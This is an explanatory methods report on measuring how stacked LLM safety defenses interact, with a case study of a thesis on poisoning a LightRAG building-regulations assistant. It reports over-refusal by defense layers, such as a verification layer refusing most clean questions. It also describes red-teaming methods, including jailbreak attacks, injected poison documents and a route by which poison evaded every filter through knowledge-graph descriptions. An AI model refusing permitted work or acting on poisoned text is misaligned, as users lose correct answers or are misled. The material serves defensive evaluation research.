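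A decoding layer changes how the model generates its answer, so switching it off means using ordinary generation with the same length limit, temperature (the setting for randomness) and other settings. Some layers do several things at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed's perturbation aggregator, for example, sends the model four copies of a request with some characters changed and takes a vote. Comparing it with a single ordinary answer measures the combined effect of the character changes and the voting. Separating the two effects would also require a vote over four unchanged copies, with enough randomness in the generation for the answers to differ.

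Identical settings don't always produce identical answers. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated 700 prompts with the model always picking the most probable next token, 6.3% of the responses differed, because grouping the prompts differently for processing could change the choice between nearly tied tokens. A layer that never acts provides an easy check for this kind of noise. Two of Bhowmik's defenses each blocked nothing in 2,250 conversation turns, yet accuracy in one conversation moved by 6.1 points with one defense and 9.1 with the other.

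For refusal training, "off" is the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from just before that training. Another model with weaker refusals is not a valid substitute, because it differs in other ways too. *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied pairs of defenses in sequence to six models, starting every sequence for a given model from the same checkpoint. The starting models had already received instruction training, so "off" meant without the new defense, not without any safety training. This approach requires a separately trained model for each combination of trained layers. If a developer normally trains the model further after teaching it to refuse, the "off" version needs that later training as well.

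### Fixing the order

Order doesn't affect which requests get through if every layer reads the same text and can only block. Luo and Han treat the guards within a stage this way, as a set in which any one can reject. But if a layer changes the text, reversing two layers can change both their joint effect and their interaction. Luo and Han tested two defenses that modify the prompt, SR and ICD. Used alone, SR cut attack success by 18.1% and ICD by 12.1%, averaged over five attacks and two models. Together they cut it by 21.9% with SR first and by 30.5% with ICD first. The separate reductions add up to 30.2%, so there is a shortfall of about 8 points with SR first and almost no interaction with ICD first (own arithmetic). Some of that difference may be noise, but an experimenter who tried only one order would have no reason to suspect that order mattered.

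An early layer can also hide the effect of a later one by stopping the test. In Maiorano's simulated chat services, the rate limit ended a multi-step test for leaks of sensitive information before the step that would have caused a leak. Maiorano therefore counted no leaks even before he switched on the component meant to remove sensitive data from answers. With the rate limit in front, this test can't show whether that component works.

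Trained layers also have an order. Meng and colleagues used preference training to make one of their small test models safer, then trained it to forget certain private facts. The second step reversed 31% of the safety gain. When they trained the model to forget first, the later safety training slightly strengthened the protection of the private facts. These results concern different risks, so they don't show which order is better overall. They also ran each sequence only once, and another run might give a different result.

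The experimenter should write down the order of the layers before the first run and keep the remaining layers in the same relative order in every configuration. The experimenter should also check that each layer still works when combined with the others. When Bhowmik wrapped four defenses around one another, one of them lost access to the agent's memory and failed on every question. That fault caused an error, but a similar one could have gone unnoticed and been mistaken for a result. If a company could deploy two layers in either order, the experiment needs five configurations instead of four: neither layer, each layer alone, and both layers in each order.

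## Choosing outcomes and scoring them reliably

Experimenters should measure four outcomes for every configuration: the attack success rate, the block rate, the false refusal rate and the share of harmless requests that get a correct answer. Measuring only protection can be misleading, because a stack of safety layers can bring the attack success rate to zero by refusing nearly every request.

A layer can cause false refusals without blocking anything itself. Alotaibi and Ahmed's safety prompt made Vicuna-7B refuse more harmless test prompts, raising the false refusal rate from 8% to 39%. On 400 harmless prompts from a benchmark built to provoke mistaken refusals, the rate rose from 16% to 86%. A layer's measured effect on false refusals depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts, so researchers should test every configuration on the same ones.

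Counting correct answers reveals damage that the false refusal rate does not measure. The perturbation aggregator in the same stack changes a tenth of the characters in each copy of a request, so it could return a fluent answer to a garbled question. To detect this, the experimenter needs some harmless requests with known correct answers.

### Why a block rate is not an attack success rate

The block rate is the share of attack attempts that a layer stops by its own decision. It is easy to measure because it can be read from the system's log without anyone judging an answer. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş scored their gateway by whether it blocked or allowed each prompt. But many blocked attempts may be ones that would have failed anyway, as with the probe on Vicuna-7B.

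Block rate can rank a less useful safety layer above a more useful one. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same 800 optimized attack prompts against each layer on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model that refuses far more readily than Vicuna. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 prompts (64%), but almost the same attacks succeeded with the probe as without it. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.965, where 1 would mean the probe changed no outcome. A filter for unusual tokens blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would have worked without the filter, so its correlation was lower, at 0.520.

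### What the grader counts as success

Experimenters usually measure attack success with an automated grader that decides whether each answer is harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight graders to the same 1,040 answers from two models under one attack. One grader counted 1.9% of the Llama-3 answers as successes and another counted 7.7%. These two graders also disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, although human labels showed little difference between the models. The grader with the higher figure counted 34 Llama-3 answers as successes that the human annotator did not, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. With such a grader, a safety prompt that makes the model explain why it won't help with a bomb could seem to increase attack success.

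Some graders count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others require harmful content. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight language models sort 900 answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Across the eight models, the share of answers labelled as something other than a refusal ranged from 38.4% to 61.4%, and the share labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three small models tended to label an answer evasive when the harmful content was in a story or a historical account. On another set of 900 answers, one of these three never used the compliance label, yet it agreed with the reference grader on 78% of the answers because most were plain refusals. Bin Safi recommends printing how often a grader uses each label, which takes no extra work and would show when a label is never used.

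The experimenter should write down the criterion before the first run and use the same grader and cutoff for every configuration. Wan and colleagues also suggest repeating comparisons with another grader to see whether the conclusion holds.

### How scoring errors become interactions

Using the same grader throughout doesn't guarantee the same errors throughout. Let a be the true attack success rate, s the share of real successes that the grader recognizes, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then, on average,

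measured rate = s × a + f × (1 − a)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show that two systems with a true rate of 50% can have measured rates of 46% and 60%, even though the grader is right 80% of the time on both. The grader's errors are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second.

The table describes an invented stack with a safety prompt and an output check that do not interact on the percentage-point scale. In the third column, the grader recognizes 90% of successes and counts 5% of failures as successes in every configuration. In the fourth column, the safety prompt makes the model surround harmful answers with disclaimers, so the grader recognizes only 60% of successes when the prompt is on.

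| Layers on | True rate | Measured, same errors throughout | Measured, more misses with the prompt on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 73% | 73% |
| Safety prompt | 50% | 47.5% | 32.5% |
| Output check | 40% | 39% | 39% |
| Both | 10% | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | +12 |

If the grader's error rates are the same in every condition, the measured interaction is the true one multiplied by s − f, so a real interaction shrinks and a zero interaction stays at zero. But if one layer changes the grader's error rates, the measurements can show an interaction where none exists. Here, the +12 looks like redundancy, although the output check removes exactly 40 points with or without the prompt.

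Layers that change the style of an answer could easily have this effect. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that adding one refusal sentence before an otherwise unchanged harmful answer reversed between 39% and 88% of the verdicts of graders built on general chat models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), one grader was 45% accurate on one model's answers to unmodified harmful requests and 58% accurate on another's. These were hard cases, since another grader had already marked every answer as harmful. The experiment didn't include defenses, but it shows that a grader's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the answers.

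### Three sources of error in one experiment

Alotaibi and Ahmed checked their own grader for errors unusually thoroughly, sending it 6,474 pairs of identical calls at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. The numerical score differed in 17.6% of the pairs, and the verdict on whether the attack had succeeded differed in 4.7%. Suppose neither of two layers does anything, so all four configurations give identical answers to 100 behaviors. If each configuration's answers were graded separately and verdicts disagreed at this rate, the measured interaction would typically be about 3 percentage points away from zero, in either direction (own arithmetic).

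The grader, a language model with its own refusal training, also abstained on 240 of 8,003 responses. Of these, 197 came from the most successful attack, which wrote fluent English. A second grader scored 152 of the 197 as successes. None of the 197 came from the configuration with the guard model, which had blocked almost everything before there was an answer to grade. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had counted every abstention as a failed attack, the bare model's attack success rate would have fallen from 74% to 66% while the rate with the guard model stayed at 3%, shrinking the guard model's effect from 71 to 63 percentage points (own arithmetic). Under that rule, a layer that made the grader abstain more often would also have seemed more protective than it was.

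The third source of error is the variation in the model's answers described earlier, which changed 6.3% of the responses when Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the same prompts. The changed answers typically matched the originals for 448 characters, then continued as different but coherent text. One version could be harmful and the other not, so even a perfect grader might give them different labels.

### Remedies and their limits

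Alotaibi and Ahmed's simplest remedy was to store the grader's verdict on each text and reuse it whenever exactly the same text came up again. A layer that leaves an answer unchanged then can't change the answer's label. Reusing verdicts doesn't help if a second run produces a different text. If the attack prompts are fixed and the filters can only block, the experimenter can avoid second runs by generating each answer once and applying every filter's recorded verdict to it. A stack with a safety prompt and any number of filters then needs two answers per attack prompt, one with the safety prompt and one without.

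They also had the grader judge each distinct response five times and took the majority verdict. Voting reduces random variation but doesn't remove it. When they compared majority verdicts from two separate sets of judgments on the same responses, 1% to 8% of the labels differed, depending on the layer. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which an attack counts as successful only if every repeated call returns a harmful verdict. This rule gives fewer false alarms but misses more real successes, and a layer that only makes answers borderline would appear to stop attacks.

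Voting cannot correct an error that the grader makes every time. Bin Safi sampled three verdicts per answer from the small graders and found that the number of compliant labels changed by at most three in 900. Adding different graders may not help either, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviors on which a panel of graders was almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

Alotaibi and Ahmed handled abstentions by using another grader, from a different developer, which judged all 240 responses and found 167 successes. They also reported how the success rate changed when every abstention counted as a failure or as a success, which gave a range of 66% to 75% for the bare model. If an interaction changes sign within such a range, the experiment hasn't established its direction.

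Only human labels can show whether the graders are right. A single annotator, one of the two authors, labeled 618 responses without knowing the grader's verdict or which layer had produced each response.

| Responses checked | Number | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's five votes split | 341 | 56%, no better than chance |
| Grader abstained | 197 | 77%, with the second grader |
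| Grader's five votes unanimous | 80 | 79% |

The annotator found 494 successes, compared with the graders' 402. Using the human labels where they were available raised attack success by 0 to 6 points, depending on the layer. That is small next to the guard model's effect, but large enough to create or hide a modest interaction. The annotator later relabeled 124 responses and gave 93% of them the same label, which shows that the annotator was consistent but not that other people would agree. The sample also had a much higher share of difficult responses than the experiment as a whole, so the agreement rates don't measure the graders' overall accuracy.

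For a factorial experiment, the human sample should include answers from every configuration, with the configuration hidden from the annotators. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a grader's performance separately for each system and attack. Given enough human labels, the experimenter can estimate s and f for each configuration and reverse the formula:

estimated true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

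In the invented stack, correcting the measured 32.5% with only the safety prompt on gives (32.5 − 5) / (60 − 5) × 100 = 50%, which is the true rate. However, estimates of s and f from few human labels are uncertain, and the corrected rate can be less precise than the measured one.

### Grouping near-copies of prompts

Ten phrasings of one harmful request don't provide as much evidence as ten different requests, because a layer that stops one phrasing will often stop the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics to prompts that share a template or paraphrase one another. If n prompts come in groups of m, and the correlation between results within a group is ρ, then

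effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 100 behaviors, ten phrasings of each and a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes for the same behavior, the 1,000 attempts provide about as much information as 182 independent ones. The correction can be much larger. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that behave badly after narrow training, groups each test prompt with its paraphrases and every answer generated from them. In one of its measurements, counting each answer as independent would have overstated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

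The experimenter should form these groups before looking at the results and merge behaviors that are the same request in different words. The experimenter can then calculate an interval for a success rate or an interaction by repeatedly resampling whole groups rather than single attempts.

### The same behaviors in every configuration

Behaviors differ greatly in how easily an attack can elicit them. Bin Safi applied the same attacks to requests from two public collections and sent the resulting prompts to the same model. According to one grader, the model didn't refuse 58.1% of the prompts from one collection and 42.8% of those from the other. If each configuration were tested on a different sample of behaviors, a gap like this could be mistaken for an effect of the layers. Testing every configuration on the same behaviors prevents this and makes the comparison more sensitive.

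McNemar's test makes this comparison for two configurations. Suppose 100 behaviors face a system with and without an output check, once each:

| | Succeeds with the check | Fails with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without the check | 40 | 12 |
| Fails without the check | 3 | 45 |

Attack success is 52% without the check and 43% with it. The 85 behaviors with the same result in both configurations say nothing about which is better, so the test uses only the 15 discordant pairs. If the check made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, is

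2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 32,768 = 0.035

where the terms in parentheses count the ways to get 0, 1, 2 or 3 heads in 15 tosses, and 32,768 is the number of possible sequences. An ordinary comparison of 52% with 43% in two unrelated samples of 100 would give about 0.20. Pairing doesn't guarantee a small value, though. If the same 9-point difference came from a split of 30 to 21, McNemar's test would give about 0.26.

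Alotaibi and Ahmed used the test on their perturbation aggregator, which lowered attack success from 74% to 65%. Across 300 pairs, 43 attacks succeeded only without the aggregator and 15 only with it (p = 0.0003). However, the 300 pairs come from three independent searches on each of 100 behaviors, and the test treats them all as unrelated. Grouping the three results for each behavior would be safer and might give a larger p-value.

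McNemar's test compares two configurations, so it can test one marginal effect but not an interaction. To measure an interaction, the experimenter can calculate the difference of differences for each behavior, coding a successful attack as 1 and a failure as 0. A behavior that succeeds only against the system with neither layer scores (0 − 0) − (0 − 1) = +1, because either layer is enough to stop it. A behavior that fails only when both layers are on scores (0 − 1) − (1 − 1) = −1. The interaction is the average score over all behaviors, and the experimenter can get its confidence interval by resampling behaviors, keeping each one's four results together.

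## Testing every combination of three layers

Yingyan He (2026) tested all eight combinations of three defense layers in a master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*. The layers protect an assistant that answers questions about UK building regulations. The attacker can add documents to the assistant's library and wants the assistant to misstate a rule, such as the width of an escape stair.

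### The assistant, the attack and the layers

The assistant runs on LightRAG, an open-source program for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant material before a language model writes the answer. LightRAG searches both passages of the original documents and a knowledge graph, a network of things and their relations that a language model extracted from the documents in advance. The library contained the government's official guidance on the regulations and a manual for them, split into 850 passages. A commercial DeepSeek model wrote the answers.

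Yingyan He wrote 150 questions with checkable answers and split them in half, keeping questions about the same rule together. The attack targeted one half and produced poison for 72 of its 75 questions, with five short documents per question. Each document was about something that appears in several parts of the regulations, such as hot water, and contradicted the regulations on where a rule applies. The other 78 questions had no poison and served as a control.

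The retrieval layer ranks passages again before the language model sees them. Its score combines relevance, signs that a passage is an outlier, and trust in the source file. Trust depends on an official list of files and their hashes, which are fingerprints computed from a file's contents:

trust = (file is on the list) + (hash matches) − (passage can't be traced to the list)

Each term is 1 or 0, so official passages get 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 and injected ones get 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

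The graph layer compares relations in the knowledge graph with a table of 145 authoritative entries and deletes any relation that contradicts the table. The generation layer, which runs last, uses a small classifier to check whether the cited evidence supports each sentence of the answer. If a sentence fails, the layer replaces the answer with advice to consult the original text.

Yingyan He registered the hypotheses and pass thresholds before the first attack, so they could not be adjusted later to suit the results. Each configuration answered all 150 questions three times because the DeepSeek service offered no way to turn off randomness. This gave 3,600 answers, 1,728 of them to poisoned questions (own calculation).

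An answer counted as correct only if it contained every required value. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value, contained none of the correct ones and was not a refusal. With no defense, 91 of the 216 answers to poisoned questions were correct, 34 were attack successes, and the other 91 met neither definition because they were incomplete or wrong in some other way.

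### Eight results

The counts in this table and the last figure in the bottom row were calculated for this report from the published rates. A clean question counts as correct if at least two of its three answers were correct.

| Layers on | Correct answers to poisoned questions, of 216 | Share correct | Refused | Attack success | Clean questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 42.1% | 0% | 15.7% | 89.7% |
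| Retrieval | 185 | 85.6% | 0% | 2.3% | 92.3% |
| Graph | 97 | 44.9% | 0% | 16.7% | 87.2% |
| Generation | 10 | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Retrieval and graph | 182 | 84.3% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 91.0% |
| Retrieval and generation | 42 | 19.4% | 76.9% | 0% | 32.1% |
| Graph and generation | 15 | 6.9% | 68.5% | 4.6% | 17.9% |
| All three | 36 | 16.7% | 79.6% | 0% | 23.1% |

Refusals count as wrong answers, so the share of correct answers falls both when the attacker misleads the assistant and when a layer causes a refusal. By this measure, the retrieval layer alone does best, and all three layers together do worse than no defense.

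With three layers, each main effect averages four marginal effects. In correct answers out of 216, with the other layers both off, then each on alone, then both on:

retrieval: (94 + 85 + 32 + 21) / 4 = +58, or +26.9 percentage points

graph: (6 − 3 + 5 − 6) / 4 = +0.5, or +0.2 points

generation: (−81 − 82 − 143 − 146) / 4 = −113, or −52.3 points

These averages were calculated for this report. The graph layer's effects are all smaller than the noise, since the undefended system alone ranged from 38.9% to 47.2% across its three repeats. This is weak evidence against checking a graph in general, because the poison contained claims about where rules apply, which a table of values can rarely contradict, and the layer could judge only 67 of the 150 questions under this attack.

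The interaction between retrieval and generation has one value for each setting of the graph layer:

graph off: (42 − 10) − (185 − 91) = −62 answers, or −28.7 points

graph on: (36 − 15) − (182 − 97) = −64 answers, or −29.6 points

The outcome is now accuracy, where higher is better, so a negative interaction means the layers together give less benefit than the sum of their separate effects. Accuracy with no defenses is 42.1%. Retrieval alone adds 43.5 points and generation alone subtracts 37.5, so the pair would reach 48.1% if their effects were additive. The measured accuracy was 19.4%, which is 28.7 points lower. The two interactions differ by only 0.9 points, so there is almost no three-way interaction.

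All the interactions together add up to −34.3 points (own arithmetic), and this one pair accounts for most of that.

Yingyan He attributes the interaction to two causes. The retrieval layer removes poisoned passages that the generation layer would otherwise have to reject, and the generation layer still withholds answers that would have been correct. The withholding probably explains nearly all of the interaction. A layer that refused three quarters of all questions at random would cut retrieval's gain from 43.5 points to about 11, and the measured gain was 14.8 (own arithmetic). The retrieval filter worked no worse alongside the other layers, since the poisoned passages never reached the model in any configuration that included it. "Interference" fits the outcome because adding the generation layer leaves unanswered some questions that the assistant answers correctly with retrieval alone.

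On the clean questions, the generation layer lowers the score by 74.4 points when used alone and by 60.3 points with the retrieval layer on. The interaction between the same two layers is therefore +14.1 points (own arithmetic), so even its sign depends on the questions.

### Averages and effects at one setting

Retrieval's main effect of +26.9 points is an average of effects that range from 9.7 to 43.5 points. Statisticians have argued since the 1930s about whether such an average is useful. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) recount an early exchange in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*. Jerzy Neyman argued in 1935 that experimenters want to know a treatment's effect at a specific setting of the other treatments, and that a factorial experiment measures those effects poorly when interactions exist. Yates replied that nobody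 had claimed the average effect was identical to the effect at a specific setting, and that only a factorial experiment can assess an interaction at all.

An intervention's main effect can be very different from its effect on its own, as in a trial that Walwyn and colleagues use as an illustration. Smokers received text messages meant to strengthen their ability to quit, messages about their opportunities to quit, both, or neither. After a month, 41% of those who received neither set reported having stopped, compared with 43% of those who received either set alone and 31% of those who received both. The main effect of each set is −5 points (own arithmetic), although neither seems to do harm on its own.

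The average is still useful to someone who doesn't yet know which other layers will be in the stack, if all the settings of those layers are about equally likely.

### The same numbers from a regression

Researchers often obtain these estimates by fitting a regression. Let R, G and V equal 1 when the retrieval, graph and generation layers are on, and 0 when they are off (V stands for verification). Then

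share correct = b₀ + b₁R + b₂G + b₃V + b₄RG + b₅RV + b₆GV + b₇RGV

*Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) calls a model like this saturated, because it contains every product of the factors. The model has eight coefficients for eight configurations, so it reproduces the measured rates exactly. For example, it gives 42.1 + 43.5 − 37.5 − 28.7 = 19.4% with only retrieval and generation on. The coefficient of RV is the interaction with the graph layer off.

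The coefficient of R, +43.5, is retrieval's effect when the other layers are off, though software often mislabels it a main effect. According to *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* (2018), such a coefficient measures a factor's effect when the other factors equal zero. If the analyst codes "off" as −1 and "on" as +1, zero lies midway between the two settings, so the coefficient reflects an average over both. *Using R formulae to test for main effects* (2014) adds that this average weights the settings equally, however much data each has.

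Going from −1 to +1 is a step of two units, so a layer's coefficient is half its main effect. For a pair of layers, the coefficient is a quarter of the difference of differences. Textbooks that follow Yates define main effects as above but halve the difference of differences for an interaction, which gives main effects and interactions the same precision. This also lets an analyst recover a layer's separate effects by adding and subtracting, as Walwyn and colleagues explain.

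The table shows all three versions in percentage points (own arithmetic).

| Term | Coefficient, 0/1 coding | Coefficient, −1/+1 coding | Effect as Yates defines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 42.1 | 38.1 | – |
| Retrieval | +43.5 | +13.4 | +26.9 |
| Graph | +2.8 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Generation | −37.5 | −26.2 | −52.3 |
| Retrieval × graph | −4.2 | −1.2 | −2.3 |
| Retrieval × generation | −28.7 | −7.3 | −14.6 |
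| Graph × generation | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| All three | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The same retrieval–generation interaction can be reported as −28.7, −7.3 or −14.6 depending on the convention, so a reader who doesn't know which one was used could misjudge it by a factor of four. Yingyan He uses the plain difference of differences, which is easiest to compare with marginal effects.

A model without the product terms gives each layer one fixed effect, regardless of which others are active. Fitted to these data, it predicts that −1.6% of answers would be correct with the generation layer alone (own arithmetic), which is impossible.

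So far the regression treats each configuration as a single rate. To calculate uncertainty, the analyst should fit it to the individual answers, coded 1 for correct and 0 otherwise, and allow for the fact that the 216 answers in each configuration come from only 72 questions. A random effect does this by giving each question its own shift up or down, drawn from a common distribution. A single shift per question still assumes that a layer helps every question equally, which could make the interval for an interaction too narrow. The better model also lets the layers' effects and their interaction vary from question to question. Because every question appears equally often in every configuration, the linear model's coefficients stay the same and only their uncertainty changes. (Logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, would measure the interaction on a different scale.)

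Yingyan He used McNemar's test and resampled groups of related questions rather than fitting a regression, and reported the interaction without a confidence interval. Two later batches were run, one after a correction to the generation layer's code and one after a correction to the graph layer's. With the graph layer off, they give interactions of −29.6 and −28.2 points (own calculation), so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one batch.

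It is much less certain that the result would hold elsewhere. The experiment covers one system, one serving model and one library. The factorial used only the attack aimed at the graph, although an attack on the text passages had succeeded more often against the undefended system. The study is also a student's thesis, and the same student wrote the questions, built the defenses and analyzed the results.

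### Low attack success through refusal

To meet the registered criterion, a defense had to at least halve the undefended attack success rate and bring it to 10% or less, which here meant a rate of 7.9% or less. Six of the seven defended configurations passed, including all four with the generation layer. In the registered test of the full stack, the attack usually succeeded on 11 questions without defenses but no longer did with them, and no questions changed in the opposite direction. The one-sided probability of this result under chance is about 0.0005. Although the full stack clearly met the registered criterion, it left the assistant giving fewer than half as many correct answers to the poisoned questions as it gave with no defense.

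The generation layer met the mark by refusing 68.5% to 79.6% of the poisoned questions, but it wasn't detecting the attack. With all layers on, it also refused 73% of the answers to clean questions, and in the registered batch it never classified a sentence as contradicted by the evidence. Every refusal followed a neutral verdict, meaning that the classifier could not confirm the sentence. This probably happened because LightRAG cites whole files rather than passages, so the classifier compared each sentence with much unrelated text. A version that checked only the relevant passages might interact differently with the retrieval layer.

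The classifier's approval was weak evidence that an answer was correct when poisoned documents were present. With only the generation layer on, 60 answers to poisoned questions got through, of which 10 were correct and 10 were attack successes. The classifier tests whether the evidence supports an answer, and the poisoned documents supported wrong answers. With the retrieval layer also on, 42 of the 50 answers that got through were correct.

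On those figures, excluding refusals from the accuracy calculation would give an interaction of +23.8 points instead of −28.7 (own arithmetic). Yingyan He rejects that measure for ranking configurations because each one is then graded only on the questions it answered.

Counting every refusal as wrong is also a judgment, since one could argue that giving no answer about fire-safety rules is better than giving a false one. The full stack gave incomplete or wrong answers to 3.7% of the poisoned questions, compared with 14.4% for the retrieval layer alone (own arithmetic), so someone who considered refusals harmless would prefer the full stack. But it answered only 23.1% of the clean questions correctly, so people would have little reason to use it. Reporting correct answers, refusals and wrong answers separately lets readers decide how much each one matters.

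Attack success would also have been a poor basis for the factorial because it is zero in both configurations that combine retrieval and generation, which creates a floor effect. *RAGuard* (2026) describes a two-layer defense with the same problem. A filter that flags suspicious documents reduces attack success to zero on its own, while a specially trained retriever on its own leaves 7.2%. Using both also gives zero, so attack success alone would suggest that the retriever adds nothing to the filter. But adding the retriever improves a second outcome, the quality of the document ranking under attack. One ranking score rises from 0.259 with the filter alone to 0.314 with both.

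### Removing documents by their origin

The retrieval layer kept attack success low without refusing anything, but it didn't check whether documents were true. In a run with all layers on, the candidates included about 55 injected passages per poisoned question. None of the 2,876 passages that reached the language model came from the 360 injected documents, because those documents were not on the official list.

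The filter's design also explains why it appeared to do no harm on clean questions. Every legitimate document was on the list and had the same trust score, so trust could not lower any of them in the ranking. In a separate test on an unpoisoned library, accuracy did not change with one version of the outlier check, though the lower confidence bound of −4.64 points was only just above the registered limit of −5. With another version, accuracy fell by 32 points.

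Such a filter could exclude a genuine new rule that nobody has added to the list. Yingyan He tested this with a real 2026 amendment and 20 questions that depended on it. The assistant answered 3 correctly without the amendment in the library, 16 with it in the library and on the list, and 17 with it in the library but not on the list. The filter withheld the unlisted amendment's passages, but LightRAG had already copied much of their content into its knowledge graph's descriptions. For 14 of 16 questions, the amendment's distinctive wording reached the language model that way.

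Poisoned text could reach the language model by the same route. Five attacks still succeeded with only the retrieval layer on, and none of those answers cited an injected passage. Yingyan He captured everything the model received for two questions of this kind from a later batch, three times each. The false claim was in the graph descriptions all six times and never in the passages. LightRAG merges these descriptions from several documents without recording their sources, so none of the three layers could check them in any of the eight configurations.

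## Choosing the scale on which layers count as independent

The interactions calculated so far compare a measured result with the sum of two effects in percentage points, but a layer's effect can also be measured as the proportion of successful attacks it stops. In the invented two-layer stack, the safety prompt lowers attack success from 80% to 50%, a drop of 30 points, or three eighths of the successful attacks. If the output check alone lowers attack success to 40%, adding the prompt would lower it to 10% if the prompt still removed 30 points, or to 25% if it still stopped three eighths of the remaining successful attacks. A measured rate of 20% with both layers would therefore count as redundancy on the percentage-point scale and as synergy on the proportional scale.

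### Three meanings of "no interaction"

Let p₀ be the attack success rate with neither layer on, p₁ and p₂ the rates with one layer on, and p₁₂ the rate with both on. There is no interaction on the difference scale if

p₁₂ = p₁ + p₂ − p₀

and none on the ratio scale if

p₁₂ = p₁ × p₂ / p₀

The third common scale uses odds, the number of successes per failure, o = p / (1 − p). A success rate of 80% means odds of 4. There is no interaction on the log-odds scale if

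ln o₁₂ = ln o₁ + ln o₂ − ln o₀

Logistic regression uses this scale. The table applies all three rules to the invented stack, assuming attack success is 20% with both layers on.

| Scale | Predicted rate with both on | Interaction at a measured 20% | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 10% | +10 points | redundancy |
| Log-odds | 14.3% | +0.41 | redundancy |
| Ratio | 25% | 0.8 (1 means none) | synergy |

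Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem for decades. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) use older data on asbestos, smoking and lung cancer, in which the risk was 0.11% with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The joint risk is 2.99 percentage points higher than adding the separate effects predicts, but only 0.78 times what multiplying the separate risk ratios predicts. The interaction is therefore positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale.

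They also note that if two factors both have an effect, they must interact on the difference scale, the ratio scale, or both. Saying that two safety layers interact, without naming a scale, therefore tells the reader little more than that each layer has an effect.

### The product rule for layers that block independently

The ratio rule has a simple meaning for layers that can only stop attacks and don't alter each other's decisions. Of the 1,000 attempts in the invented example, 800 succeed against the bare system. The safety prompt lets through 500 of these (62.5%), and the output check lets through 400 (50%). Suppose that, among the 800, whether the prompt stops an attempt is unrelated to whether the check does. The check then lets through half of the 500 that get past the prompt, so 250 attempts succeed, or 25%. In general,

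p₁₂ = p₀ × (p₁ / p₀) × (p₂ / p₀) = p₁ × p₂ / p₀

Under this rule, both layers stop 150 of the same attempts by chance, while the difference rule allows no overlap. For layers that only block, "no interaction" in percentage points therefore means that the two layers never stop the same attempt, which is unlikely when neither mechanism responds to the other. If both layers are strong, it is impossible. Two layers that each cut attack success from 80% to 30% would have to reach −20% together, so any possible result counts as redundancy.

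The log-odds rule doesn't describe independent blocking either. If attack success in the invented stack were the 25% that independence predicts, logistic regression would give an interaction of +0.69, which an analyst might mistake for redundancy. The log-odds and ratio scales give nearly the same result when successes are rare. According to VanderWeele and Knol, researchers often use 10% as the cutoff for rare, and the rate has to be that low in every group. An effective attack on an undefended model succeeds far more often than that.

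Drug researchers know the product rule as Bliss independence, after the biologist Chester Bliss, who studied the joint action of poisons in the 1930s. They usually write it in terms of the share affected. If E₁ and E₂ are the shares that each drug affects alone, then

E₁₂ = E₁ + E₂ − E₁ × E₂

For safety layers, E is the share of otherwise successful attacks that a layer stops. The prompt stops 37.5% and the check stops 50%, so together they should stop 37.5 + 50 − 18.75 = 68.75% of the 800 attacks, which again leaves 250. An attack that fails against the bare model is like an insect that would have died without any poison, and toxicologists correct for those deaths using an untreated group.

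The rule works only with attack success rates. In the invented stack, 20% of attacks fail with neither layer on, and 50% and 60% fail with one or the other layer on alone. Applied to these failure rates, the rule would predict that 150% of attacks fail with both layers on.

### Leaving out the undefended rate

Multiplying the two success rates gives too low a figure for independent layers because it counts the attempts that fail without any layer twice. In the invented stack, the product is 50% × 40% = 20%, but each rate already includes the 200 attempts that fail without any layer.

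The plain product p₁ × p₂ is correct if every attack succeeds against the undefended system (p₀ = 1). It is also correct if p₁ and p₂ are instead the shares of all attempts that pass each filter, and the filters block independently. The product is then the share that passes both filters, though the model may still refuse some of those attempts.

Alotaibi and Ahmed use the plain product as their independent case. For two layers facing the same inputs, they write the joint success rate as

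p₁₂ = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

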